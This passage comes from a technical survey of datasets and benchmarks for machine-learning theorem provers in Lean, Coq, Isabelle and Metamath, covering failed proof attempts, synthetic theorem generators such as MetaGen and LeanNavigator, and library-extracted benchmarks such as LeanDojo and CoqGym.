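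The variant that solved 75.6% is the most informative about the failures. It read the failed steps and learned when to backtrack, but it did not learn to produce such steps because they were excluded from the training loss, the error that training reduces. An and colleagues suggest that TrialMaster did better because exploring some dead ends gave it a fuller view of the problem. A simpler explanation is that every model takes wrong turns, and this variant had not practiced continuing after them, which matters because it can take several steps to establish that a branch contains no proof.

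Models trained on longer records of failed attempts did worse than those trained on shorter ones. An and colleagues think that too many failed paths lower the quality of the training data. Part of the drop may also come from their limit of 1,500 words per search, since a model that learns to try more wrong paths will reach the limit sooner.

The experiment covered only propositional logic, and results elsewhere are less encouraging. In *Partial Label Learning for Automated Theorem Proving*, Zombori and Indruck (2025) trained plCoP, a prover for first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists". They trained it to favor the steps of known proofs and, in some versions, to avoid the steps of failed derivations. When it learned from the shortest known proofs, adding failures lowered the number of solved problems from 1,175 to 1,168 on one collection and raised it from 547 to 591 on another.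 They concluded that failures bring no easy improvement. Results also vary a lot between runs, so the gain on the second collection could be partly luck.

### APRIL's manufactured errors

PropL's generator can search for a proof of any formula, so it can record the attempts that fail. No such generator exists for mathematics in general, and Mathlib stores only finished proofs. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Chess and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces APRIL, a dataset of 260,125 faulty Lean proofs made from 39,492 correct ones. About 40% of the correct proofs are fragments of Mathlib proofs, and the rest come from two collections of mostly competition-style problems.

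Wang and colleagues introduced errors in four ways:

| Type of error | How they made it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | replace one library theorem in the proof with a related one | 154,870 |
| Tactic | replace one to three tactics with similar ones | 62,150 |
| Multi-line | delete the end of the proof and have a language model rewrite it | 24,786 |
| Line | delete one line and have a language model fill it in | 18,319 |

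Wang and colleagues compiled every altered proof in Lean and kept only the ones that failed. Each entry stores the faulty proof, the correct proof, Lean's error message and the proof state at the point of failure. It also includes an explanation of the error and a suggested fix, both written by the language model DeepSeek-V3. An entry pairs a single failure with a repair close to it, rather than recording a sequence of attempts as PropL does.

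The test set has 1,835 faulty proofs derived from 200 theorems that do not occur in the training data. A model receives the faulty proof and Lean's feedback and has one attempt to write a version that compiles. Training on APRIL raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, from 1.1% to 27.4%, or to 31.2% when it was trained only to repair and not to explain. The success rate of Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a specialized prover, rose from 15.5% to 34.6%.

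These totals hide a large difference between the types of error.

| Model | Theorem | Tactic | Line | Multi-line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 0.5% | 1.8% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 26.8% | 39.7% | 16.0% | 13.2% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B, before | 7.9% | 17.3% | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B, after | 34.1% | 38.9% | 18.5% | 14.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-8B, before | 12.7% | 19.6% | 20.0% | 19.4% |
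| Goedel-Prover-8B, after | 36.8% | 41.7% | 18.5% | 20.8% |

Qwen improved on every type of error. The two specialized provers improved greatly on swapped theorems and tactics but hardly at all on line and multi-line errors. A program introduced the swaps, and a model can undo one by finding the one name that doesn't fit. Provers may rarely make this kind of error themselves. The line and multi-line errors are probably closer to real failures, because they come from a language model that was trying to write correct code. The samples are small, at 200 and 144 items, and a version of Goedel-Prover trained only on line errors, without explanations, reached 25.5%. Still, the results give little reason to think that APRIL as a whole makes a good prover better at repairing its own mistakes.

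*MathAdv* (2026) reports that models' failed proofs often start from a reasonable idea but then skip a necessary step, use an unsuitable tactic, cite a theorem that doesn't exist or repeat themselves without progress. APRIL's tactic swaps resemble the unsuitable tactics, but its theorem swaps always insert a theorem that exists, so they cannot imitate an invented one. The large share of theorem errors in APRIL follows from how many swaps the program made, although Wang and colleagues write that it reflects how common such mismatches are in practice.

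They also tried more realistic ways to produce failed proofs. Asking a language model for an "interesting" error kept producing the same few superficial changes. Translating proofs into ordinary language or another proof assistant and back gave results that differed too much from the original or still compiled. They also collected real failures from one prover and asked a second prover to repair them, but the second usually wrote a new proof from scratch. A real failure may have no correct proof close to it, in which case a dataset of small repairs cannot include it.

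### Recording real attempts

An alternative is to save the attempts that provers already produce. For *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026), Milikic, Bamas and colleagues assembled 4.84 million Lean programs, each labelled by whether the compiler accepted it. Lean accepts 44.8% of them, which leaves about 2.7 million failures. Some of these come from APRIL, but many are attempts the researchers sampled from their own model.

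This collection is meant for training models that predict Lean's response, because checking proofs takes up much of the time in training a prover. The best practical combination of two models predicted the verdict correctly for 87.8% of 68,932 test programs. Milikic and colleagues then trained a prover using Lean's verdicts when they arrived quickly and predicted verdicts otherwise. Compared with using Lean alone, each training step took about 31% less time, and the prover's pass@1 on *miniF2F* was 62.2% instead of 62.4%.

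Predicting why a proof fails was much harder. The overlap between predicted and actual feedback, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.969 for valid proofs and 0.623 for invalid ones. Milikic and colleagues suspect that failures are too varied to predict well. If so, a useful collection of failures must be larger than a collection of proofs. It may also need regular updates, because a prover's mistakes change as it learns. During training, the share of invalid proofs that the predictor wrongly accepted rose from 17.8% to 28.9%.

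Agents that work with Lean over many rounds produce similar data. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) reports that individual agent configurations made about 1,000 to 1,500 calls to Lean while translating mathematics, and recommends using the logs as training data.

Records of human attempts are far smaller. Ringer, Sanchez-Stern and colleagues (2020), in *REPLICA*, modified Coq to log the work of intermediate and expert users for a month. The logs contain enough detail to reconstruct hundreds of sessions. Jain, Barke and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Proof?*, recorded more than 18,000 events, including every edit and every call to the checker, while eight experts worked in F* and Verus, programming languages in which developers prove properties of their code.

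Both studies found behavior that a finished proof does not show. Experts using F* often told the checker to accept a claim temporarily so they could work on something else, and experts using Verus commented out parts of the code for the same reason. Jain and colleagues report that more than 75% of the proof attempts in the Coq study required changes to the original definitions or specifications. People often respond to a failed proof by changing what they are trying to prove. Benchmarks with fixed statements do not allow this, so human records might be less useful for training provers on such benchmarks than for teaching provers to develop new theory.

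### When stored failures do harm

The main evidence against using failed attempts concerns models that are given them at test time. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) tested two models on hard *miniF2F* problems, varying the information in the prompt and allowing four attempts for each version. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| Contents of the prompt, besides the problem | Qwen3.6-27B (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (of 137) |
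|---|---|---|
| Instruction to prove the theorem | 45 | 34 |
| Instruction and notice of an earlier failure | 33 | 35 |
| The same, with the model's failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The same, with the failed proof and Lean's error message | 40 | 12 |
| The same, with a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

Each model did much worse when shown its own failed proof. DeepSeek-Prover copied that proof exactly in 60.8% of its answers and Qwen in 16.6%. A failed proof of a different theorem lowered performance little or not at all. Adding Lean's error message offset the drop only for Qwen, mostly on 50 problems where the failed proof used outdated Lean 3 syntax. Neither model did better when shown its failures than when starting from scratch. The same was true in longer runs of 64 attempts on 11 problems per model, where Qwen reached 44.5% with its past failures and error messages and 62.8% without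 them.

This does not contradict the TrialMaster result, because Li and Li did no training. TrialMaster was trained on about 220,000 examples of what to do after a dead end, whereas the models they tested had only the prompt. The format may also matter, since TrialMaster read individual dead ends with an explicit instruction to leave them, while Li and Li showed complete failed proofs, which are easy to copy.

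Some systems therefore use failures without giving the model whole failed proofs at test time. The prover in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) tended to repeat the same failed proofs, so when it returns to an earlier state, it receives a compact note of the dead end and the changes that led there. BFS-Prover, which *LeanPolish* (2026) describes, uses rejected tactics only during training, as examples of what to avoid.

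A stored failure can also be wrong or out of date. Lean may run out of time while checking a proof, and a careless builder would record this as a failure. Milikic and colleagues gave 870 such proofs more time, and 463 of the 797 that finished were correct. Changes to Mathlib, Lean's library, can also cause failures. In Li and Li's experiments, 93% of the unknown names in DeepSeek-Prover's failed attempts had been valid in the 2024 version of Mathlib. Builders can avoid most of these problems by leaving out timeouts and storing Lean's message and the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib with each attempt. With these precautions, saving failures for training seems worthwhile, since provers produce them anyway and later users can ignore them.

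### Failed attempts in a test set

The case for recording failed attempts is weaker for test sets. An ordinary benchmark item needs only a statement, because Lean checks the answer and other people's failed attempts don't affect the score. Publishing a complete search with each item would be harmful, since a successful search ends with the proof, which could contaminate the training data of later models.

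Failures do belong in a test set when the task is about them, as in APRIL's repair test or the prediction of Lean's verdicts. *FormalRewardBench*, by Ulusan and colleagues, also tests models on failures. It has 250 pairs of a correct and an incorrect proof, and a model has to pick the correct one without running Lean. Some of the incorrect proofs are real failures by provers, with added comments that defend the faulty reasoning. A model gets credit only if it picks correctly when the two proofs are shown in either order, so random guessing would score 25%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 59.8%, and the best specialized prover scored 24.4%. Ulusan and colleagues attribute the provers' low scores to being trained to write proofs but not to detect errors. The incorrect proofs in such a test need to be realistic, for the same reason as in APRIL.

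Builders of ordinary benchmarks can learn from failed attempts without publishing them, because error messages can reveal broken items. In Li and Li's experiments, all 6,360 attempts on 30 of the problems failed with the same error, because the statements use a notation for sums that Mathlib no longer accepts. An earlier screening had recorded only that no attempt succeeded, so the 30 problems had seemed difficult.

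## MetaGen and LeanNavigator: generating theorems where even sampling is impossible

An and colleagues could draw PropL's theorems evenly because intuitionistic propositional logic is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given formula is provable. Most mathematics needs a richer logic. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no such algorithm exists for first-order logic, and none exists for Lean's type theory, which is richer still.

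A program can still number the formulas of these logics and pick one at random, but it cannot always tell whether that formula is a theorem. Searching all possible proofs in order will eventually find a proof if one exists, but otherwise the search may never end. With a time limit, the dataset represents only the theorems that one prover can find in that time, which are probably the easier ones. Small formulas can be very easy. In *Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs* (2012), a prover proved or disproved 89,145 of 97,727 formulas with up to four variables in a single step.

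No program, however clever, can take any size as input and draw evenly from all first-order theorems of that size. If one could, it would give us a way to decide whether any formula is a theorem, which Church and Turing proved impossible. We would run the program on every possible sequence of coin flips, shortest first, and record the theorems it produced and their total probability so far. A fixed vocabulary has a finite number F of formulas of a given size, so each theorem of that size would have a probability of at least 1/F. Once the recorded runs covered more than 1 − 1/F of the probability, any formula of that size not yet on the list could not be a theorem. The same argument rules out uneven sampling if every theorem of a given size has some known minimum probability.

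### Drawing proofs instead of theorems

The alternative is to generate proofs and keep the theorems they prove. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) describes a proof system for propositional logic as an algorithm that takes a proof and outputs the formula it proves. The same approach works in richer logics, because checking a finished proof is mechanical even when finding one is not. Going through all proofs in order eventually lists every theorem. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, calls this by its old name, the "British Museum algorithm", and comments that it yields almost nothing anyone would call mathematics.

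Such a list is complete, but drawing proofs from it at random does not sample theorems uniformly. A theorem's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its proofs, so theorems with many proofs or short proofs come up too often.

A toy example shows both effects. Its theorems have the form p1 → x ∨ (y ∨ z), where x, y and z are each p1 or p2 and at least one of them is p1. The generator assumes p1 and flips a coin between `Or.inl`, which commits it to proving x, and `Or.inr`, which leaves y ∨ z to prove. After `Or.inr`, it flips again to choose y or z. The disjunct it proves must be p1, and it flips a coin for each of the other two to choose p1 or p2.

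| Theorem | Proofs (the steps that choose a side) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| p1 → p1 ∨ (p1 ∨ p1) | left; right, left; right, right | 4/16 |
| p1 → p1 ∨ (p1 ∨ p2) | left; right, left | 3/16 |
| p1 → p1 ∨ (p2 ∨ p1) | left; right, right | 3/16 |
| p1 → p1 ∨ (p2 ∨ p2) | left | 2/16 |
| p1 → p2 ∨ (p1 ∨ p1) | right, left; right, right | 2/16 |
| p1 → p2 ∨ (p1 ∨ p2) | right, left | 1/16 |
| p1 → p2 ∨ (p2 ∨ p1) | right, right | 1/16 |

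Sampling evenly would give each theorem a probability of 1/7. Instead, the first comes up four times as often as the last. The fourth and the last have one proof each, but the fourth is twice as likely because its proof is one step shorter.

Discarding repeats would solve the problem in this example, since a long enough run produces all seven theorems. When there are infinitely many theorems, no run produces them all, and the unlikely ones mostly stay missing. A builder can't correct the probabilities afterwards either, because that would require knowing every proof of each theorem. In an undecidable logic, no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of even its shortest proof.

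The bias toward short proofs is also a practical problem. *INT* (2020), which generates inequalities for testing provers, reports that applying axioms at random often yields theorems with short proofs. Its generator instead starts from a trivial statement and transforms it one axiom at a time so that the result needs a longer proof.

Biased samples can still make good training data. In *Training a First-Order Theorem Prover from Synthetic Data* (2021), a prover learned only from random consequences of the axioms in ten domains. It solved 72% of test problems from TPTP, a standard problem library, compared with 42% for a basic untrained version.

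### MetaGen: recombining Metamath proofs

Wang and Deng (2020), in *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems*, tried to steer the sampling toward theorems like those people prove. Their generator, MetaGen, works in Metamath, where a theorem consists of a conclusion and any hypotheses it needs, and a proof step substitutes expressions for the variables of a known theorem. For example, one library theorem has the hypothesis A = B and the conclusion (A F C) = (B F C). Substituting 2 for A, 1 + 1 for B, 2 for C and + for F gives a new theorem with the hypothesis 2 = 1 + 1 and the conclusion 2 + 2 = (1 + 1) + 2.

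MetaGen starts with a stock of human proofs and all their subproofs, stored as trees. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a known theorem, favoring those that human proofs use often.
2. For each hypothesis of that theorem, find proofs in the stock whose conclusions fit it, and let a neural network choose one. This determines what to substitute for the variables in the hypothesis.
3. Let a second network write expressions for any variables that occur only in the conclusion.
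4. Attach the chosen proofs to the new step and add the result to the stock.

The fourth step makes longer proofs possible. If one proof derives x = 1 from x² = 1 and x > 0, and another derives x > 0 from x³ > 0, joining them gives a proof of x = 1 from x² = 1 and x³ > 0.

Both networks learned by imitating human proofs. Wang and Deng also tested a version of MetaGen that makes these choices at random. They used the output to train an existing prover, Holophrasm, and tested it on 2,720 theorems from set.mm, Metamath's main library.

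| Human proofs in training | Synthetic theorems | Generator | Test theorems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,179 | none | | 454 |
| 2,179 | 1 million | random | 457 |
| 2,179 | 1 million | learned | 472 |
| 4,358 | none | | 476 |
| 21,786 | none | | 557 |
| 21,786 | 10 million | random | 565 |
| 21,786 | 10 million | learned | 600 |

With all the human proofs, ten million synthetic theorems raised the success rate from 20.5% to 22.1%. With a tenth of the human proofs, a million synthetic theorems helped about as much as another 2,179 human proofs. The random generator's gains of three and eight theorems could be chance, so resemblance to human mathematics seems to have mattered more than quantity. Random theorems helped more when the prover had no human proofs to learn from. In that case it proved 346 test theorems, compared with 312 for a baseline that needed no training proofs.

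MetaGen scales well and could generate a million theorems per run, with memory as the main limit. Its coverage is narrower than you might expect from that number, because every hypothesis has to match an expression in a proof that MetaGen already has. It therefore cannot generate theorems with unfamiliar assumptions.

Its rule against duplicates is also weak. MetaGen treats two proofs as equivalent if they have the same hypotheses and conclusion, which doesn't catch special cases of known theorems. One of the published samples, for complex A and B, is

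$$\sin(A+B) = \frac{e^{i(A+B)} - e^{-i(A+B)}}{2i}$$

Wang and Deng consider one sample fairly interesting, but it is only the standard formula for the sine with A + B in place of a single variable. They call another sample, (3 × 1) + (1 + 0) = 1 + 3, trivial. They also removed trivial proof steps, those whose goal was just an instance of a known theorem, from part of the training data. Without this filter, the best result fell from 600 to 574.

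A worse kind of triviality comes from contradictory hypotheses, which imply anything. MetaGen keeps out most false hypotheses, such as 1 = 2, by requiring hypotheses to match existing expressions, but joining proofs can still combine incompatible ones. For example, it could derive x = 1 from x = 5 and x² = 1. Wang and Deng found no easy remedy, because checking whether hypotheses are consistent can be as hard as proving theorems in general. They kept the joining step, arguing that much interesting mathematics comes from combining hypotheses.

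### LeanNavigator: turning proof states into theorems

*Generating Millions Of Lean Theorems With Proofs By Exploring State Transition Graphs* (Yin and Gao, 2025) introduces LeanNavigator, which applies tactics to a proved Mathlib theorem and treats each proof state it reaches as a possible new theorem. For example, applying the tactic `rw [mul_comm a b]` to the theorem a * b * c = b * (a * c) for real numbers swaps a and b on the left, which leaves the goal b * a * c = b * (a * c). One more tactic proves this goal, so it is also a theorem, with a one-line proof.

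The difficulty is finding tactics that apply to a given state, since Mathlib has hundreds of thousands, counting the theorems that can serve as tactics, and few of them fit. Yin and Gao reduce the choice with tactic templates, which have placeholders instead of variable names. For example, `rw [mul_comm a b]` and `rw [mul_comm x y]` both become `rw [mul_comm {var0} {var1}]`. A neural network is trained to map states and templates to vectors so that each state is near the templates that work on it.

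For each state, LeanNavigator retrieves the 100 nearest templates, fills them with the available variables and hypotheses to make at most 200 tactics, and runs these in Lean. It adds every new state to a queue and explores the earliest ones first. It stops after 30 minutes or 200,000 transitions per theorem. It keeps the states that are at most eight tactics from a finished proof, each with the shortest proof it found.

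Retrieving templates is much faster than having a language model write each tactic. In two minutes per theorem, LeanNavigator reached 2,035 states on average, while ReProver, a prover trained on Mathlib's proofs, reached 22. Processing Mathlib took 28 days on one machine and produced 4.7 million theorems, about 40 for each of the 112,000 in ReProver's training data.

These theorems cover statements close to those in Mathlib, not a class of theorems that one could define independently. Searching the nearest states first favors statements a few steps from an existing theorem, and the eight-tactic limit excludes longer proofs. Yin and Gao report that the average Mathlib proof has only 3.8 tactics, so the limit is less restrictive than it sounds.

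Near-duplicates are a more serious problem. Yin and Gao require the states to be distinct but describe no other filter for repetition or triviality. To show that the method can reach meaningful new theorems, they start from (a * b)⁻¹ = b⁻¹ * a⁻¹, a basic fact about groups, and arrive in two steps at

$$(a b)^{-1} = (a b)^{-1}(a b)(b^{-1}a^{-1})$$

The added part, (ab)⁻¹(ab), equals the identity element. The printed proof cancels it and then proves the original theorem. It also includes two unnecessary steps, one that removes a factor of 1 and another that puts it back. Training on such variants may teach a model to simplify expressions, but as test items most of them would measure the same skill as the original.

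Yin and Gao tested the data by training two language models on it. The larger one, with 350 million parameters, solved 39 of 117 exercises from *Mathematics in Lean*, the official Mathlib tutorial, and 104 of 493 problems in *miniF2F*. ReProver solved 30 and 99. Their smaller model, with 80 million parameters, solved 25 and 52.

This is weak evidence that the dataset helps. The models also differ in design, and ReProver writes its tactics one byte at a time, which is a handicap when each theorem has a two-minute limit. A fairer test would have been to train the same model on Mathlib's original proofs. The lead of five problems on *miniF2F* could easily be chance. The larger lead on the tutorial may be partly due to overlap, because some of its exercises, such as a * 1 = a, restate facts in Mathlib.

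### Would anyone want the theorem?

The theorems from both generators, like PropL's formulas, have no informal originals, so they cannot be misformalizations. Every item also comes with a checked proof, so it is true. Whether anyone would want the theorem remains an open question, and Lean's kernel cannot check that.

Gangloff tested how well a program can predict which theorems mathematicians value. One measure of value was whether contributors to Mathlib had listed a theorem among the main results of its file. A model based on features of the statement and proof ranked a listed theorem above an unlisted one from the same area in 78% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A theorem scored higher if its proof was long relative to its statement, built on a deep chain of earlier results, or drew on several areas. A language model that read only the statements was right in 76% of pairs, and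 the two models combined were right in 81%.

The method was much worse at choosing among close variants, which make up most of LeanNavigator's output. Gangloff had a language model write duller versions of theorems that mathematicians had singled out. Without clues from the surrounding text, the feature-based model picked the original in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing.

Some recent generators therefore judge a theorem by what it helps to prove. In *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, Ota, Osa and Harada (2026) had an agent discover tens of thousands of theorems of classical propositional logic from three axioms and one rule. They discarded special cases of other discoveries, a filter that would have removed MetaGen's sine formula, and preferred theorems that were hard for the agent to prove again. The final library had 38 theorems. GPT-5 and GPT-4o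 solved more of 30 textbook problems when the prompt included this library, so the theorems were useful to provers other than the one that found them. *CompassPlay* (2026) measures usefulness during training, by rewarding a generator for Lean statements that push the prover's parameters in the same direction as a known proof would. One version also rewards novelty relative to the starting theorem.

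Usefulness to human mathematicians is harder to measure. *MathlibLemma* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to propose routine facts that Mathlib lacks. Of 9,148 proposals, 4,317 passed a correctness check by the same model and compiled in Lean, in some cases after repairs. The team then removed 289 that `aesop`, one of Lean's automatic tactics, could prove at once. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) uses the same test for triviality and checks novelty with `exact?`, a command that searches the library for a theorem that proves the goal directly. Both tests take little compute, but they can miss a known fact stated in an unfamiliar form.

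GPT-5.1 wrote the statements before anyone had proved them, so some of the remaining 4,028 are false. Models proved 1,506 of them. Experts then attempted 138 of the unproved ones and proved 107, while most of the other 31 lacked a necessary hypothesis. There is also a problem similar to faithfulness, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge: a repair that makes a statement compile can change the fact it was meant to express.

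Liu and colleagues also submitted six of the proved lemmas to Mathlib after tidying them by hand. Its maintainers accepted three and rejected one as redundant, and the other two had not been pursued further when the paper was written. Acceptance is the most convincing evidence of usefulness from any of these generators, though six hand-picked lemmas are weak evidence about the other 1,500. Although each statement cost only about five cents to produce, Liu and colleagues chose not to submit the rest because the expert review required would burden Mathlib's volunteers.

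## LeanDojo and CoqGym: benchmarks extracted from existing proof libraries

Somebody wanted each theorem in an existing library enough to write a proof of it, which is often not true of generated theorems. Benchmark builders can extract tens of thousands of these theorems. Each comes with a proof, so all of them are provable, and later proofs rely on many of the statements, which tends to expose mistakes in them. The drawbacks are that the benchmark can include only what the library's contributors chose to formalize, and that the proofs are already public.

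### How LeanDojo extracts a library

A Lean source file lists the tactics of a proof but not the proof states between them, which Lean computes when it runs the file. The file also refers to library theorems by short names, which several theorems may share. For *LeanDojo*, Yang, Swope and colleagues (2023) therefore modified Lean to record the proof states and the theorem each name refers to as it processes a library, and ran this version on Mathlib.

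For each file, LeanDojo saves the syntax tree and the list of imported files. For each tactic, it saves the proof state before and after. It also records the premises, which are the library theorems and definitions that a proof uses, along with their full names and locations. Part of the record for a short theorem about angles looks like this:

| Tactic | State before | State after | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|
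| `split` | −π < π/2 ∧ π/2 ≤ π | two goals: −π < π/2 and π/2 ≤ π | none |
| `linarith [pi_pos]` | −π < π/2 | no goals | `real.pi_pos`, with its file and line |

The tactic `linarith` proves inequalities by linear arithmetic, and here it uses the fact that π is positive. The source file has only the short name `pi_pos`, and LeanDojo adds the full name.

A proof can only use premises from earlier in its own file or from imported files, so the import lists are needed to work out which premises are available. On average, 33,160 of the dataset's 130,262 premises are available for a theorem, and a prover has to find the few that help.

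The resulting benchmark covers Mathlib as of October 2023 and has 98,734 theorems and 217,776 tactics. About 59% of the tactics name at least one premise. These figures are for Lean 3, which Lean 4 was then replacing. A parallel version for Lean 4 has 102,514 theorems.

LeanDojo can also replay proofs. It puts Lean in the state at the start of a theorem, runs a tactic and returns either the new state or an error. Provers need this during a test, and it is easy to get subtly wrong. Yang and colleagues replayed correct human-written proofs from Mathlib and found that an earlier tool, lean-gym, rejected 21.1% of them, while LeanDojo rejected 1.4%. Most of lean-gym's errors came from short names that Lean matched to the wrong definitions. In one proof, lean-gym's environment differed slightly from the original, so Lean read `read` as `monad_reader.read` instead of `buffer.read` and the tactic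 failed. A tool with this fault lowers a prover's test score by rejecting correct proofs, and it penalizes correct proofs in training.

### The random and novel-premise splits

Yang and colleagues set aside 2,000 theorems for testing and another 2,000 for validation (tuning a model before the final test). The obvious method is to pick them at random, but Mathlib's contributors often write several similar theorems in a row. Two neighbors in the file on quaternions, a number system that extends the complex numbers, are

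$$\overline{\bar{a}\,b} = \bar{b}\,a \qquad\text{and}\qquad \overline{a\,\bar{b}} = b\,\bar{a}$$

where the bar stands for the conjugate. Both have the same proof, `rw [conj_mul, conj_conj]`. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a model can solve the test item by repeating what it has seen.

The benchmark therefore has a second split, called novel premises, in which the proof of every test theorem uses at least one premise that no training proof uses. Both quaternion theorems use `conj_mul`, so this split cannot put one in training and the other in the test set. The table gives the share of test theorems that each prover proved in one ten-minute attempt. ReProver, LeanDojo's own prover, retrieves 100 possibly relevant premises before it writes a tactic.

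| Prover | Random split | Novel premises |
|---|---|---|
| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% |
| The same model without retrieval | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| `tidy`, a Lean tactic without machine learning | 23.8% | 5.3% |

ReProver's score is about twice as high on the random split, and the gap is larger in Lean 4, at 48.6% against 19.9%. Yang and colleagues conclude that random splits let models succeed by memorizing similar proofs.

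That probably explains part of the drop, but the last two rows suggest another cause. `tidy` learns nothing from the training set, and Yang and colleagues did not train GPT-4 on it either, yet both lost a larger share of their successes than ReProver did. The novel-premise theorems must therefore be harder in themselves. One likely reason is that this test set excludes every theorem whose proof uses no premises, and many of those are easy. The drop from 51.2% to 26.3% thus reflects both memorization and difficulty, and we cannot tell from the table how much each contributes.

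The random test set is representative of Mathlib because near-duplicates are common there. It gives a fair idea of how a prover would do on another lemma in a familiar file. The novel-premise split is a better guide to how it would do on unfamiliar mathematics, but its theorems are not typical of the library.

### CoqGym, PISA, set.mm and LEAN-GitHub

Other proof assistants have similar datasets. *Learning to Prove Theorems via Interacting with Proof Assistants* (Yang and Deng, 2019) introduces CoqGym, built from 123 Coq projects, including the standard library. PISA, described in *Thor* (2022), combines Isabelle's main library with the Archive of Formal Proofs, a large collection of user contributions. For Metamath, *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) extracts the proof steps of set.mm. For Lean itself, *LEAN-GitHub* (Wu, Wang and colleagues,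 2024) collects Lean 4 proofs from repositories other than Mathlib, mainly as training data.

| Dataset | Theorems | Recorded steps | Steps per theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanDojo (Lean 3) | 98,734 | 217,776 | 2.2 |
| LEAN-GitHub (Lean 4) | 28,597 | 218,866 | 7.7 |
| CoqGym (Coq) | 70,856 | about 645,000 | 9.1 |
| PISA (Isabelle) | about 240,000 | 2.49 million | about 10 |
| set.mm (Metamath) | about 38,000 | about 3 million | about 79 |

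The PISA total is the sum of two figures from *HybridProver* (2025), about 70,000 theorems in the main library and 170,000 in the Archive. LeanDojo's average is low partly because it includes theorems whose proofs use no tactics.

The last column is a poor measure of how hard the theorems are, because a step means something different in each system. In Lean and Coq, a step is a tactic, which may do a lot of work automatically. Isabelle proofs often state an intermediate fact and then prove it, and PISA counts these as two steps. *Magnushammer* (2023) gives an example in which one line of a proof states that a positive whole number m has a predecessor k, then proves this with an automatic method and a named library fact.

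Metamath's substitution steps are much smaller than tactic steps. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, the library uses the theorem that A = B and B = C together imply A = C. The step substitutes 3 + 2 for A, 4 + 1 for B and 5 for C, which leaves two goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The second is the definition of 5, and the first needs more steps. The original goal doesn't contain 4 + 1, so the prover has to come up with it. In Lean, the tactic `ring` proves the whole equation at once.

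The datasets also differ in how they separate training from testing. CoqGym keeps whole projects apart, so the test theorems involve definitions that are absent from the training data. Yang and Deng's prover solved 12.2% of the test theorems alone and 30.0% when combined with external automatic provers, compared with 4.9% for Coq's built-in automation. PISA puts all of Isabelle's main library in the training set. According to *Baldur* (2023), PISA's test set has 6,336 theorems after the removal of some malformed entries, although earlier work used a random 3,000. Polu and Sutskever picked about 1,000 test theorems from set.mm at random. When proving a test theorem, their prover may use only theorems that come earlier in the library, but its training data includes proofs that come later.

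Extraction loses some material at every stage. Wu and colleagues found 237 Lean 4 repositories, with roughly 48,000 theorems by a keyword count. They discarded 90 repositories written for outdated versions of Lean. Of the other 147, only 61 compiled without changes, so the team wrote scripts to guess the right version of Lean and to compile stray files one at a time. They extracted about 42,000 theorems, of which 28,597 had usable tactic proofs. CoqGym likewise leaves out projects that do not compile. Old and neglected projects are therefore underrepresented in both datasets.

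Information about a proof can also be lost even when its theorem is in the dataset. LeanDojo's records are incomplete for proofs that give the proof term directly instead of using tactics. CoqGym stores premises in the form that Coq's kernel uses, without the notation that people read. Neither dataset includes failed attempts, which PropL records, because both are extracted from finished proofs.

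### What population a library represents

LeanDojo is close to complete for a well-defined class, the theorems in Mathlib on one day in October 2023. It scales only in part, because extracting another theorem takes no human labor but someone has to write the theorem first. The set.mm library grew from about 38,000 theorems in 2020 to 43,920 in January 2025, according to *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms* (2025). Isabelle's collection seems to grow faster. When *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) repeated the PISA extraction with Isabelle 2022 instead of Isabelle 2021, the number of steps rose from 2.49 million to 3.02 million.

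A random sample of a library gives every theorem the same weight, whether it is a famous result or a one-line lemma about quaternions. Mathlib has many such one-line lemmas, because contributors need them to build larger proofs and to make the library convenient. The `tidy` tactic can prove nearly a quarter of the random test set, which gives some idea of how routine these lemmas can be. A LeanDojo score therefore mostly measures how well a prover handles the everyday work of building a library. This is useful to know, but few people would call it a measure of mathematical ability.

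Polu and Sutskever found that Metamath's library, set.mm, by contrast, mostly contains well-known, high-level theorems and few technical lemmas that resemble textbook exercises, so they generated extra arithmetic problems for training. Even among mathematics libraries, the typical theorem depends on what contributors consider worth recording. In LEAN-GitHub, the most prominent words in theorem names include "Logic", "FirstOrder" and "Matroid". Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of variety, though it could also mean that a few large projects dominate.

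The Coq and Isabelle collections also contain many proofs about software and hardware. CoqGym includes CompCert, a C compiler proved correct in Coq. *CompCert4Lean* (2026), which describes how AI agents moved CompCert to Lean in six weeks, notes that much of the mature work on program verification still exists only in Coq. A prover may therefore do worse on CoqGym than on LeanDojo because of the subject matter rather than the language. If agents can move large projects this quickly, the difference in content between the libraries may shrink.

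### Proofs about programs

*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the subject from the language by taking proofs about programs from Lean projects. It contains 500 theorems from 23 repositories on compilers, programming languages, cryptographic circuits and similar topics. One theorem is that if a command turns one memory state into another under one definition of running a program, then a chain of small steps does so under a second definition. Both definitions belong to the project, so knowing Mathlib is of little use.

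VeriSoftBench differs from the usual mathematical benchmarks mainly in how much its theorems depend on the surrounding project. Each theorem depends on an average of 37.9 items from its own project, directly or through other definitions. The average is 3.0 in Verina, a set of short programming tasks, and zero in PutnamBench, a set of competition problems.

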